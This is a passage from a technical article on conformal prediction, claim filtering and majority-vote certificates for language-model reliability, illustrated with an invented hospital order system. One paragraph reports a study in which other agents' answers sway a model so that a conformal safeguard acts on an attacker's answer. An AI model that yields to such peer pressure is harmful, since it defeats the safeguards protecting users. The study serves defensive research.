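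Such a set also doesn't identify which member is right. If the hospital's system returned five draft orders, one of them probably correct, a pharmacist would still have to find the correct one.

### Deleting doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto's method returns a single text and makes it less specific until it is probably right. A model that gets Abraham Lincoln's exact birthplace wrong may still be right that he was born in Kentucky. The method treats each statement as standing for the set of all statements that would imply it, so "born in Kentucky" has a larger set than "born in Hodgenville, Kentucky". A statement is correct exactly when its set contains the truth, so a coverage guarantee for the set is also a correctness guarantee for the text, and nobody has to write the set out.

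The method works by deleting claims. GPT-4 writes a response, splits it into separate claims and gives each a support score. The better-performing score counts how many of five additional responses contain the claim. The system keeps only claims whose score reaches a threshold. To set that threshold, the method first finds, for each calibration response, the lowest value at and above which all the remaining claims are true. It then sorts these values and takes the one at the usual rank, which would again be the 181st of 200.

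Here the guarantee bounds the probability that the final text contains at least one claim that the reference material doesn't support. An empty text counts as a success.

Mohri and Hashimoto tried this on 50 biographies, 50 questions from Google searches and 50 maths problems. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found many errors in earlier labels from crowd-workers. They calibrated on half of each dataset and tested on the other half, for 1,000 random splits. Average correctness followed the target closely, but correctness on individual splits varied with a standard deviation of about 9 points, as expected with 25 calibration cases.

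Deleting about half of the claims in GPT-4's biographies raised the share that were fully correct from roughly a quarter to about 80%. For the search questions, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by 15 points. For maths, deleting about a tenth produced the same gain. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the filter removed his date and place of birth and a claim about award nominations, but kept the claims about his newspaper career, books and teaching.

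### Keeping a chain of reasoning intact

Unlike most claims in a biography, the steps in an argument depend on one another. In the usual proof that √2 is irrational, "p² is even" follows from "p² = 2q²". If a filter deletes "p² = 2q²" and keeps "p² is even", it leaves no false sentence, but the reader can no longer see why p² is even.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by changing the definition of a correct output. An output has coherent factuality if each claim follows from the question, accepted facts and the claims before it. The method draws a graph with arrows from each claim to those that depend on it. It first deletes the claims with risky scores, then every claim that relied on a deleted one. The guarantee bounds the probability that the surviving text contains a claim that is wrong or lacks support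 from what precedes it. The definition doesn't require claims to be relevant. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026), which adopts a similar definition, points out that a consistent series of non-sequiturs would satisfy it.

In *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026) measured how much text remains after filtering. They used GPT-5-mini's solutions to 202 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, averaging 7.3 claims each, and 710 shorter responses from FELM, a benchmark covering reasoning, maths, science and general knowledge. They compared the original score, based on how often a claim recurs when the model answers again, with one trained to keep as many true claims as possible. The trained score also uses features such as a claim's position and its connections in the graph.

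| Dataset and target | Recurrence score: coverage | Recurrence score: claims kept | Trained score: coverage | Trained score: claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 97% | 97.1% | 10% | 96.6% | 24% |
| MATH, 95% | 94.9% | 20% | 95.6% | 32% |
| MATH, 90% | 89.7% | 46% | 89.6% | 82% |
| FELM, 95% | 95.1% | 42% | 95.4% | 46% |
| FELM, 90% | 90.1% | 69% | 90.5% | 71% |

Coverage is close to the target in every row, but the amount of text kept varies widely. GPT-5-mini's MATH solutions were fully correct 81.2% of the time, so keeping every claim would give 81.2% coverage. Raising that to about 95% meant deleting two thirds of the text with the trained score and four fifths with the original. Much of the deleted text must have been correct, since most of the solutions contained no error. At targets of 98% and 99% on MATH, the trained method deleted everything, because too few of the calibration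 solutions contained errors to set the threshold reliably. The trained score also did not always keep more text. On FELM at a 92% target, it kept 53% of claims, compared with 61% for recurrence.

Two examples from Hittesdorf and colleagues show that recurrence can be a poor guide to whether a claim is correct. One solution used Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's coefficients to its roots. All 12 claims were correct, but the model seldom used the formulas when it answered again, so the recurrence filter deleted all 12. Filtering by the trained score kept nine. In another solution, a false claim recurred consistently, so the recurrence filter kept it along with the other six claims.

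If an engineer had treated the repeated answers as independent evidence, the recurring false claim would have looked almost certainly true. The conformal guarantee doesn't require the repeated answers to be independent. Recurring errors also appear in the calibration set, where they count as failures and make the threshold stricter, so fewer claims survive the filtering.

All these methods limit the false claims that remain in an output, but not the true claims that are removed. If a filter deletes "the patient is allergic to penicillin" from a summary, everything left may still be true. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as separate targets. Its "no-false" guarantee bounds the probability that the output includes any false claim, and its "no-miss" guarantee bounds the probability that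 it omits any true one. The method compares a risk score with a threshold as the chain of reasoning grows, and stops when the score is too high.

At a 90% target, the no-false version achieved 90.8% on MATH, 92.1% on GSM8K (a set of school maths problems) and 89.9% on general-knowledge questions, keeping 35%, 27% and 25% of the claims. The no-miss version achieved 89.4%, 90.2% and 90.0%, but removed only 7%, 4% and 10% of the claims. These are averages over 100 random splits. With these scores, a filter that excludes nearly all errors discards most of the text, while one that rarely loses a true claim removes very little. Each guarantee applies to its own version of the output, so an engineer cannot claim both for the same text.

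Stopping during generation also requires a risk score that never falls as the text grows. Otherwise, the output could become acceptable again after the system had stopped. A learned score may not meet this condition, so Wang and colleagues add a penalty for each extra claim. A penalty large enough for every possible input is impossible to compute, so they estimate it from the calibration data, and their guarantee depends on how good that estimate is.

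### Certifying the start of a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace is the series of steps a model writes to reach an answer. When the answer is wrong, the early steps are often still right. Cheung and colleagues keep those steps and give the rest to another model or a person to repair. Their method, CROP, takes any score that estimates the risk of error at each step and returns the longest opening run of steps whose scores are all at or below a threshold λ.

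In one of their examples, a boy has 30 fire, 20 grass and 40 water cards, loses eight water cards and buys 14 grass cards. The task is to find the chance of picking a water card. The trace correctly starts with 90 cards and finds that 32 water cards remain, but then gives the new total as 90 + 14 = 104, which leaves out the eight lost cards. That step scored 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156, so CROP kept only the first two steps. A second model continued from there, calculated the correct total of 96 and answered 33%, instead of the original trace's 31%.

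The loss is 1 if the returned prefix contains a step that the annotators marked as an error, and 0 otherwise. A more permissive λ never shortens the prefix, so it never lowers the loss. Conformal risk control therefore applies, and it bounds the probability that the prefix contains an annotated error. For GSM8K, Cheung and colleagues calibrated on about 264 traces with a 5% target, so at the chosen λ, at most 12 of those traces could have an annotated error in the prefix.

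They tested six datasets at that target, scoring the steps with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a model trained to judge reasoning steps, either alone or combined with other features. Between 4.3% and 5.1% of prefixes contained an annotated error. The prefixes kept 97% of steps for simple arithmetic, 90% for the human-labeled PRM800K, 82% for GSM8K, 47% for ProcessBench, 28% for Math-Shepherd and 22% for PRMBench. Short prefixes are partly unavoidable on PRMBench, where 96% of traces contain an error.

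The score's quality affects the prefix's length in a way that ordinary accuracy measures don't capture. A score can rank every wrong step above every right one and still perform badly, because a single false alarm on the first step leaves the prefix empty.

The 5% is the risk of error averaged over all traces, including those with no errors, so the risk in a flawed trace can be much higher. In the arithmetic and GSM8K data, only 14% of traces contained an annotated error. Among those, roughly 30% to 38% of the prefixes included an error, depending on where the first one occurred. A third of 14% is about 5%, so the guarantee holds, but largely because most traces had no annotated errors to filter out. The guarantee also covers only errors that the annotations identify. A stronger language model labeled the GSM8K data, so any mistake it shares with the scoring model is not counted.

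A clean prefix also doesn't guarantee a correct final answer. Cheung and colleagues gave four models the certified prefix and asked them to repair their answers. They compared these with the answers the models gave after seeing the question alone, the full trace, or the full trace only when the same kind of calibration accepted it. The certified prefix did best in five of eight combinations of model and dataset, by up to 5.5 points. With Llama 3.1 8B, it scored about a point below the best alternative on both datasets.

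A Llama model had also written the original traces. On arithmetic problems where the original answer was wrong, Llama repeated that answer 13% of the time when it saw only the question, 32% after the certified prefix and 74% after the full trace.

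## When does a conformal guarantee fail, or hold without being useful?

CROP met its 5% target on average, yet about a third of the prefixes it took from flawed traces contained an error. Averages can hide the same problem in any conformal guarantee. Suppose the hospital's sets contain the right route for 90% of orders, and 50 of every 1,000 orders are for children. If the sets miss the right route in 25 of those 50 orders and in 75 of the other 950, the guarantee still holds, but coverage is 50% for children and 92% for adults. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a more extreme case, in which a doctor's predictions are wrong for every patient under 25 and better-than-promised coverage of older patients keeps the average on target.

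A single threshold tends to produce such gaps because hard cases have worse scores than easy ones. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) simulated prompts of varying difficulty, with 50 candidate answers each. Using one threshold for all prompts gave 90.2% coverage on average, but 57.4% in the worst-covered difficulty group.

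### Why no method can promise 90% for every input

Ideally, coverage would be 90% for each input separately. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem, due to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman, that shows why this is impractical for intervals that predict a number, such as a fall in blood pressure. If a method guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α at almost every input, whatever the distribution of the data, then its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input, except those with a positive probability of recurring exactly.

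This is because the calibration data almost never include the exact input in question, so they cannot rule out that outcomes there differ from those nearby. A method that must be right under every possibility therefore has to allow for any outcome. A claim filter held to the same requirement has to delete nearly every claim.

A weaker aim is 1 − α coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the inputs. A crude method is to lower the overall miss rate to αδ. Even if every miss then falls in one group, that group's miss rate is at most αδ/δ, or α. To guarantee 90% coverage for every group with at least 5% of its orders, the hospital would need 99.5% coverage overall, and much larger sets. Barber and colleagues proved that no distribution-free method can do substantially better. An engineer can still get useful guarantees for a limited collection of groups chosen in advance.

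### Thresholds that vary with the input

The simplest remedy is a separate threshold for each group, but this leaves fewer labelled cases for each threshold. Of 200 calibration orders, about ten would be for children. The 90% threshold for children would then be the worst of ten scores, and there is an 11% chance (0.8^10) that its true coverage is below 80%. Groups can also overlap, since an order may be both for a child and written at night.

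Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, handled overlapping groups by making the threshold a function of the prompt's features. They fitted it with quantile regression, which estimates the level that a chosen share of scores stays below, given those features. In their test on biographies, coverage under a single threshold varied with how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. Their method kept coverage accurate for famous and obscure people alike, by deleting more claims about the obscure ones. (They allowed up to three false claims per biography, because the scores were too weak to support a useful guarantee of none.)

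A learned combination of scores raised the share of claims kept on medical questions from 24% to 39% at a 90% target. Cherian and colleagues also let the guaranteed level vary by prompt, with the aim of keeping about 70% of the claims. For a question about the shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee removed almost the whole answer, and lowering the guarantee to 63% kept almost all of it. The 63% guarantee fairly describes what the system can support, but it allows a 37% chance that the answer contains a false claim.

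Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, did not use group labels. A small neural network predicts a suitable threshold from the prompt's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt's meaning. They divide each score by this prediction, then use separate cases to calibrate one threshold for the rescaled scores. The marginal guarantee holds even if the predictions are poor, but coverage within groups improves only if they are good. They tested the method on texts in eight categories with an 80% target.

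| Coverage at an 80% target | One threshold | Adaptive threshold | One threshold per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, landmarks | 73.3% | 79.0% | 80.1% |
| Mistral 7B, inventions | 85.6% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B, artworks | 65.1% | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B, movies | 87.7% | 80.0% | 80.2% |

Across all eight categories, the adaptive threshold reduced the average gap between coverage and its target from 3.6 to 0.9 points for Mistral and from 6.5 to 0.9 for Gemma. But coverage varied more from one random split to the next, typically by 5 or 6 points instead of 3 or 4. Both methods deleted about four fifths of the correct claims. The adaptive threshold changed which categories lost the most text but hardly changed the total amount deleted.

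Ye and colleagues apply a similar idea to sets of sampled answers. In their simulation, coverage of the worst group rose from 57.4% to 88.7%, and the average set shrank from 16.7 answers to 15.5 because easy prompts needed fewer. On GSM8K with a 95% target, coverage of the worst fifth of problems rose from 80% to 88%, with sets half as large. But always returning one answer gave 87% coverage on the worst fifth and 96% overall, so the adaptive threshold added little there. It helped more on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with a 70% target. One version raised coverage of the worse of two groups from 49% to 69%, compared with 56% for always returning one answer.

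### Unlucky calibration sets and rare errors

Coverage varies between calibration sets of 200 cases with a standard deviation of 2 points, which shrinks slowly as the sets grow. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance for n cases as α(1 − α)/(n + 2), so reducing the standard deviation to 1 point takes about 900 cases. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas calculate in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) that with only 30 cases, there is about a 15% chance that true coverage is below 85%, and a 4% chance that it is below 80%.

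For rare errors, the main obstacle is getting enough labelled cases. A target miss rate of 1 in 100,000 requires at least 99,999 of them. With fewer, the system must return every possible answer or delete every claim. With exactly 99,999, the threshold is the most extreme score, so one labelling mistake could determine it. The miss rate would average 1 in 100,000 over all possible calibration sets, but 37% of sets would give a higher rate, and 5% would give more than 3 in 100,000.

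### When new cases stop resembling the calibration cases

Coverage depends on the mix of inputs, just as a failure rate does. If children's orders rise from 5% to 20% of the hospital's total and nothing else changes, overall coverage drops from 90% to 84%.

A change of model can have a similar effect. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) filtered answers from Qwen3-4B after calibrating either on its own answers or on human-annotated claims from GPT-4. Calibrating on the GPT-4 claims could bring the share of fully factual answers below the target, most noticeably in maths. An engineer who keeps an old threshold after a model update takes the same risk.

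Chen and colleagues also replaced some true claims in test answers with plausible false ones. As the share of these planted claims rose, factuality fell well below the target. Calibrating on answers with the same share of planted claims brought factuality back to the target but left many more answers empty. When the calibration answers contained 10% planted claims and the test answers 25%, factuality remained far below the target. This remedy therefore requires a good estimate of how many false claims the inputs will contain.

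An attacker can also change a model's answers without changing the question. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, a 2026 study, calibrates models that answer alone and then shows them other agents' answers. It tests an existing conformal safeguard that either acts on an answer or escalates it. When the attack flipped an answer, the safeguard acted on the attacker's answer 12% of the time with a pooled predictor and 71% of the time with Qwen2.5-32B, the largest single model in the study.

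*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that calibrating each step of an agent's run separately gives no guarantee for the whole run. Even if every step had a valid 5% limit on misses, up to half of all ten-step runs could contain a miss. The 5% limit may also fail, because an agent's actions alter its later inputs, and an early mistake can lead it into a situation unlike any calibration case.

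One way around this is to treat a complete run as a single case, because whole questions can be exchangeable even though the steps within a run are not. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, let an agent choose its own searches and write an answer before they filter its claims. The drawback is that a labelled run of 50 steps counts as one calibration case, and any change to the agent requires new runs.

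### Weighted and online corrections

If only the mix of inputs has changed, the engineer can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. Let r(x) be how many times as common input x is in use as in calibration. For a new input x, calibration case i gets the weight

r(x_i) / (Σ_j r(x_j) + r(x))

The remaining weight, r(x) divided by the same total, goes to an infinitely bad score, which stands in for the unknown score of the new case. The threshold is the score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α. If every r is 1, this is the ordinary conformal rule.

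The correction assumes that the relationship between inputs and right answers has not changed, and that the engineer knows r. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that r is infeasible to estimate reliably for whole prompts because the space of possible texts is too large. An unusual prompt can also make the result useless. With 200 calibration cases of weight 1 and a new prompt of weight 30, the infinite score gets 13% of the total weight, so no finite threshold can cover 90% of it.

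Lin and colleagues instead estimate r from embeddings, using a classifier trained to distinguish calibration prompts from new ones. They then replace the new prompt's weight with the largest calibration weight. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, this gave more reliable coverage than the unweighted method. The method still depends on the embeddings capturing whatever has changed. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) addresses changes in the mix of subpopulations. Its guarantee assumes a multicalibrated domain classifier, one whose probabilities are accurate within many overlapping groups.

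Weighting inputs can't correct for the effect of other agents' answers. The questions are the same, so every r is 1, but the model scores the answers differently.

An online correction adjusts the threshold as results come in. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, updates the working error level after each case:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A miss makes the next set larger, and a success makes it slightly smaller. For any sequence of cases, the miss rate over T cases differs from α by at most (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ)/(γT). With α_1 = 10% and γ = 0.01, this limit is 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 0.9 after 10,000.

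This correction doesn't assume exchangeability, but it requires somebody to supply the right answer after each case. It also controls only the average miss rate over time, so all the misses could fall on children. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, researchers have not yet studied how time-series conformal methods carry over to agents whose own actions cause the shift.

### Labels written by a model

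Calibration requires judging each claim, and researchers often leave that to a model. In Cherian and colleagues' medical experiments, GPT-3.5 both wrote the answers and judged the claims by comparing them with reference answers. Rehman and Yeh likewise used one model family to write, split and label the answers in each experiment.

As with CROP's annotations, the guarantee then covers only errors that the labelling model would reject. If the guarantee limits those errors to 5% of outputs, and another 3% contain only errors that the labelling model accepts, the true failure rate could be 8%. In the hospital, a labelling model that mistakes a child's weight in pounds for kilograms would label the excessive dose correct during both calibration and testing, so the measured coverage would not reveal the problem.

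Random labelling errors can make a system abstain more often, even when its error rate stays within the target. *SCOPE* (2026) calibrates models that judge which of two responses is better and abstain when they are unsure. In one experiment, the researchers flipped up to 20% of the calibration labels at random and measured errors against the original labels. The noise led to a stricter threshold, so the error rate fell further below the 10% target, but the models also answered fewer comparisons, and almost none in many settings with 20% noise.

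Human checks of model-made labels can be too small to reveal shared errors. Rubashevskii and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with human judgements on 40 claims. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.898, and most disagreements were of the safer kind, in which GPT-4o marked a correct claim as wrong. But even if GPT-4o had accepted no false claims in the sample, the 95% upper limit on the share of claims that are false but accepted would be about 7%.

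### Reaching the target by deleting the answer

Empty answers count as successes, so if a share N of answers still contain text after filtering, and a share s of those are fully supported, the overall success rate is

1 − N + N × s

A filter that empties 95% of answers therefore reaches a 95% target even if every remaining answer contains an error.

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured this in systems that search for documents several times before answering. With GPT-4o-mini on HotpotQA, whose questions require several documents, 97.2% of outputs were fully supported at a 95% target. But only 10.8% of outputs contained any text, and 78.5% of those were fully supported. On Natural Questions, a set of real web search queries, raising the target from 85% to 95% cut the share of non-empty answers from 46% to 10%. The non-empty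 answers did not become more reliable, as the share that were fully supported fell slightly, from 74% to 72%.

In Rehman and Yeh's experiments with search agents, the filter did improve the remaining answers, although it still deleted many. These are the results for GPT-6 Luna at a 95% target:

| Dataset | Fully supported before filtering | Non-empty after filtering | Fully supported among non-empty answers |
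|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81% | 36% | 95% |
| Natural Questions | 65% | 17% | 89% |
| TriviaQA | 85% | 51% | 96% |

Each experiment in both studies used 60 questions, half of them for calibration. With only 30 calibration scores, the threshold for a 95% target was the most extreme score, which probably made the filtering harsher than it would be with more data. The graph-based filter in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* avoided severe deletion, keeping close to 80% of the claims while reaching 90% factuality.

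Filtering may remove the part of an answer that mattered even when some text remains. Chen and colleagues therefore also measure whether the remaining text contains enough correct information to answer the question. One version of this measure includes only answers that were sufficient before filtering, to separate harm done by the filter from the model's own omissions. A medication order that gives the right drug and route but no dose would count as fully factual but insufficient.

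## What does a majority vote over repeated samples establish?

A conformal filter makes an answer more reliable by returning less of it, while voting returns a whole answer chosen from several attempts. In self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, a system sends one model the same question several times and returns the most common final answer, even if the reasoning varied between calls. The invented hospital uses this method for its draft orders.

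The usual argument for voting goes back to a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that each juror reaches the right verdict with probability p, independently of the others. As the jury grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches 1 if p is above one half and 0 if p is below it. With p at 60%, the majority is right 65% of the time in a jury of three, 75% in a jury of 11 and 98% in a jury of 101. With p at 40%, the figures are 35%, 25% and 2%.

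With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. It only has to be the modal answer, the one the model gives most often. An answer with a probability of 40% will win a vote over enough samples if the other two have 30% each.

In the theorem, p is the probability that a call answers one particular question correctly. A model can have a good average over many questions and still have a p below one half on some of them. A majority vote over 11 calls cuts model A's error rate from 10% to 0.03% because its errors are random, but leaves model B's at 10% because it gets the same questions wrong every time. As the number of calls grows, any model's error rate under voting approaches the share of questions on which its most common answer is wrong.

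### How many calls find the modal answer

Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the two most likely answers to a question, and let δ be the gap between them. The vote can miss the modal answer only if some rival gets at least as many votes. Each call raises the modal answer's lead over that rival by 1, lowers it by 1 or leaves it alone, and on average raises it by at least δ. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent bounded quantities can stray from its expected value, then gives the rival a chance of at most exp(−nδ²/2) after n calls. Adding up the rivals, with m possible answers, gives

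P(the vote misses the modal answer) ≤ (m − 1) exp(−nδ²/2)

*Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) proves this bound and some sharper ones. If a model gives the four possible answers to a question probabilities of 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, the bound shows that 205 calls are enough to find the modal answer with 95% probability. One of the sharper bounds replaces the exponential with (1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²)^n and lowers this to 117. The true requirement is between 50 and 60. If the top two answers were 10 points apart instead of 20, the first bound would give 819 calls.

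All of this relies on the near-independence of separate calls on one prompt.

### Deciding when to stop

The engineer knows none of these probabilities beforehand. She would like to watch the votes arrive and stop as soon as one answer is clearly ahead, but an ordinary significance test is not valid when used this way. If two answers are equally likely and she repeats a 5% test after every vote, with no limit on the number of votes, one of them is certain to look like a clear leader at some point by chance.

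An e-process avoids the problem by treating evidence as winnings from a bet. Suppose she suspects that answer r is more probable than answer a. She starts with 1 unit of money, and before each call she stakes a fraction λ of what she has on r. A vote for r multiplies her money by 1 + λ, a vote for a multiplies it by 1 − λ, and any other vote leaves it unchanged. After N_r votes for r and N_a votes for a, she has

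(1 + λ)^N_r × (1 − λ)^N_a

If r is no more probable than a, the bet is at best fair, so her expected money is never more than 1, whatever stopping rule she uses. If she stops when she reaches 20 units, her chance of getting there is at most 1 in 20, because a higher chance would put her expected money above 1. More generally, if the tested hypothesis is true, an e-process has probability at most α of ever reaching 1/α, which is Ville's inequality (1939). With λ = 0.5, eight votes to none give her 25.6 units, which is enough to reject the hypothesis at the 5% level, while nine votes to one give 19.2, just short of the 20 required.

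The Martingale Majority Certificate, a stopping rule from Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, runs two such bets at once. (A martingale is the mathematical name for a fair game.) Before each call, the rule fixes the current leader and runner-up. One bet backs the leader against the runner-up, and the other backs it against all the remaining answers combined. Sampling stops when both bets reach 1/ε, where ε is the tolerated chance of certifying an answer that isn't the modal one. If the budget runs out first, the system returns the leader without a certificate. The expected number of calls is roughly

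2(p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)² × ln(1/ε)

At the 5% level, that is about 120 calls for the question above and about 8 for a question whose top two answers have probabilities of 90% and 5%.

The second bet causes trouble when the answers are scattered. Suppose the modal answer has probability 30% and no rival has more than 5%. The modal answer would be obvious from the votes. But the answers outside the top two add up to at least 65%, so the second bet loses money and the certificate rarely comes.

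Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, replace that bet. Their rule tests a single answer, which the engineer has to name before the voting begins. (She could take it from a first call and leave that call out of the count.) The rule certifies the named answer as the modal one when two conditions hold together. The bet against the runner-up must reach 3/ε, and a lower limit on the named answer's probability must exceed an upper limit U on the probability of any answer that has not yet appeared. After t votes, U is the smallest u for which

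(1 − u)^t / u ≤ ε/3

The numerator is the chance that an answer with probability u does not appear in t votes. Dividing by u accounts for up to 1/u such answers. With ε = 5%, U is about 12% after 50 votes and 6.6% after 100. The bet and the two limits can each fail with probability ε/3, so the total failure probability is at most ε.

In one simulation with answers distributed roughly as a language model's might be, CITE certified the modal answer within 512 votes in 93% of trials. The majority certificate did so in at most 0.2% of trials, even with 2,048 votes. The difference was smaller on real models. With gpt-oss-20b on olympiad science problems, where it gave about 250 different answers per problem, CITE certified about twice as often as the majority certificate. On ER-REASON, a benchmark of emergency-room decisions, Qwen3-30B's answers were so consistent that CITE issued a certificate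 at least 98% of the time, after an average of 12 votes.

Ota and colleagues state that such a certificate concerns the model's own distribution of answers, not whether the answer is correct. If a model usually gives a certain kind of heart-attack patient too low a priority, that wrong priority will usually be certified. The pounds-for-kilograms error in the invented hospital would also be certified quickly, because every draft contains the same excessive dose. The first draft determines the leader, and eight more drafts win both of the majority certificate's bets if λ is 0.5. The pharmacist can still conclude from a certificate that further calls would probably not change the order, and save money by not making them.

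### When the majority is wrong

The exponential bound applies equally when the most probable answer is wrong. Suppose the 50% answer in the earlier example is wrong and the 30% answer is right. A single call is then right 30% of the time, but a vote over 117 calls is right at most 5% of the time. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, state as a law that more votes help on questions where the right answer is the most probable one and hurt where some wrong answer is more probable.

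Training can reduce the number of calls a certificate needs without making answers any better. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model keeps learning while in use and is rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan show that, at its optimum, this training multiplies the majority answer's probability by a constant and rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. If the constant is e (about 2.7), the 50% answer rises to 73% and the 30% answer falls to 16%. By the formula above, a certificate then needs about 16 calls instead of 120, whether or not the majority answer is correct.

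Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, asked two small models each of the 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions in GPQA Diamond 64 times. A majority vote over the 64 calls was less likely to be right than a single call on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting greatly improved accuracy on a few questions. The largest gain on a question was 66 percentage points for Qwen and 70 for Llama, and the largest losses were 47 and 46.

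The 56.6% figure overstates the harm from voting because it includes questions the models already usually failed. If a model gets a question right 5% of the time, voting lowers that to nearly zero, and the question counts as harmed even though accuracy fell by only about 5 percentage points. Both models were also weak for this test, since guessing among four options would score 25%. A stronger model would have fewer questions that voting harms, but those questions would still account for nearly all the errors that remain after a large vote.

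Bahuguna also tried to predict which questions voting would harm. Under one rule, the system made eight calls, accepted the majority answer if at least 75% of them agreed, and otherwise voted over 64. This scored within 0.2 percentage points of always voting over 64, while using 63% of the calls for Qwen and 71% for Llama. The rule therefore saved money but prevented almost none of the harm. Among the questions with the highest agreement, the majority was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Llama's majorities were right more often when agreement was low than when it was high.

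The probability the model gave its final letter was no better at identifying the correct call within a question. Even when a Qwen call disagreed with the majority of the other calls, the model typically gave its chosen letter at least 700 million times the probability of the next most likely letter. The model's reasoning has already settled on an answer by the time it writes the letter, so the probability reflects that earlier choice more than whether the answer is correct.

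A majority vote can pick a wrong answer even when the model performs well above chance. Li and Long made nine calls per problem on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. A wrong answer got more votes than the right one on 28.4% of problems for gpt-4.1-mini and 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. A wrong answer got at least six of the nine votes on 6.2% and 11.8% of problems, respectively.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether these wrong majorities arise simply because the model prefers a particular wrong answer to a given question, without any hidden dependence between the calls. They used some of the runs on each question to estimate how often the model gives each answer, simulated independent votes at those rates, and compared the simulated agreement with the agreement in another run whose majority was wrong. For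 five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement on both GPQA Diamond and the maths competition AIME. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME, but the GPT-4.1 data came from a different sampling procedure, which may explain the lower figures. At least for the open-weight models, calls can be independent in the way the voting bounds require and still agree on a wrong answer.

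Agreement among samples does provide some information. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan found that the leading answer tended to be less dominant for harder problems in MATH-500. In the data Zhang and colleagues analysed, agreement predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.85. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct case scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Zhang and colleagues call agreement "graded evidence, not certification", which is consistent with these figures.

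### Using labelled questions to bound the error rate

To establish anything about correctness, the engineer needs questions with known answers. If she fixes every detail of the voting procedure and runs it on n labelled questions from real use, she can treat the whole vote as one system and put a Clopper–Pearson limit on its error rate. Each wrong majority counts as a failure, so the limit doesn't depend on the calls being independent or the modal answer being right.

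In practice she will try several procedures, with different prompts, temperatures and numbers of votes, and keep the best. As with conformal thresholds, the winner may owe its place to luck, and a PAC-Bayes certificate corrects for the selection. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", and the "Bayes" part refers to weights that she gives the procedures before seeing any results.) In the version from Li and Long, with M procedures of equal weight, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all the procedures and all values of n at once:

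kl(observed error rate ‖ true error rate) ≤ [ln M + ln(2√n · n(n + 1)/δ)] / n

Here δ is the tolerated chance that the certificate fails, and kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) measures how badly a true rate p fits an observed rate q. The upper limit is the largest true rate that still satisfies the inequality. The ln M term accounts for choosing among M procedures. The n(n + 1) factor lets her look at the results after every question and stop when she likes. If she gave a procedure weight w in advance, ln(1/w) replaces ln M, so she can give a favoured procedure a smaller penalty by accepting larger penalties for others.

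With three procedures and no errors in 1,024 questions, the certified upper limit on the error rate is 2.1% at 95% confidence, whereas the rule of three gives 0.29% for one procedure chosen beforehand. Most of the difference comes from the freedom to stop at any time. Fixing the number of questions in advance and correcting only for the choice among three procedures would lower the limit to 0.40%.

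Li and Long tried this with two models. Each row of the table gives the procedure that made the fewest errors on the labelled questions.

| Questions and model | Votes | Labelled questions | Error rate on them | Error rate on other questions | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, gpt-4.1-mini | 5 | 659 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 17 | 659 | 6.2% | 7.3% | 14.4% |
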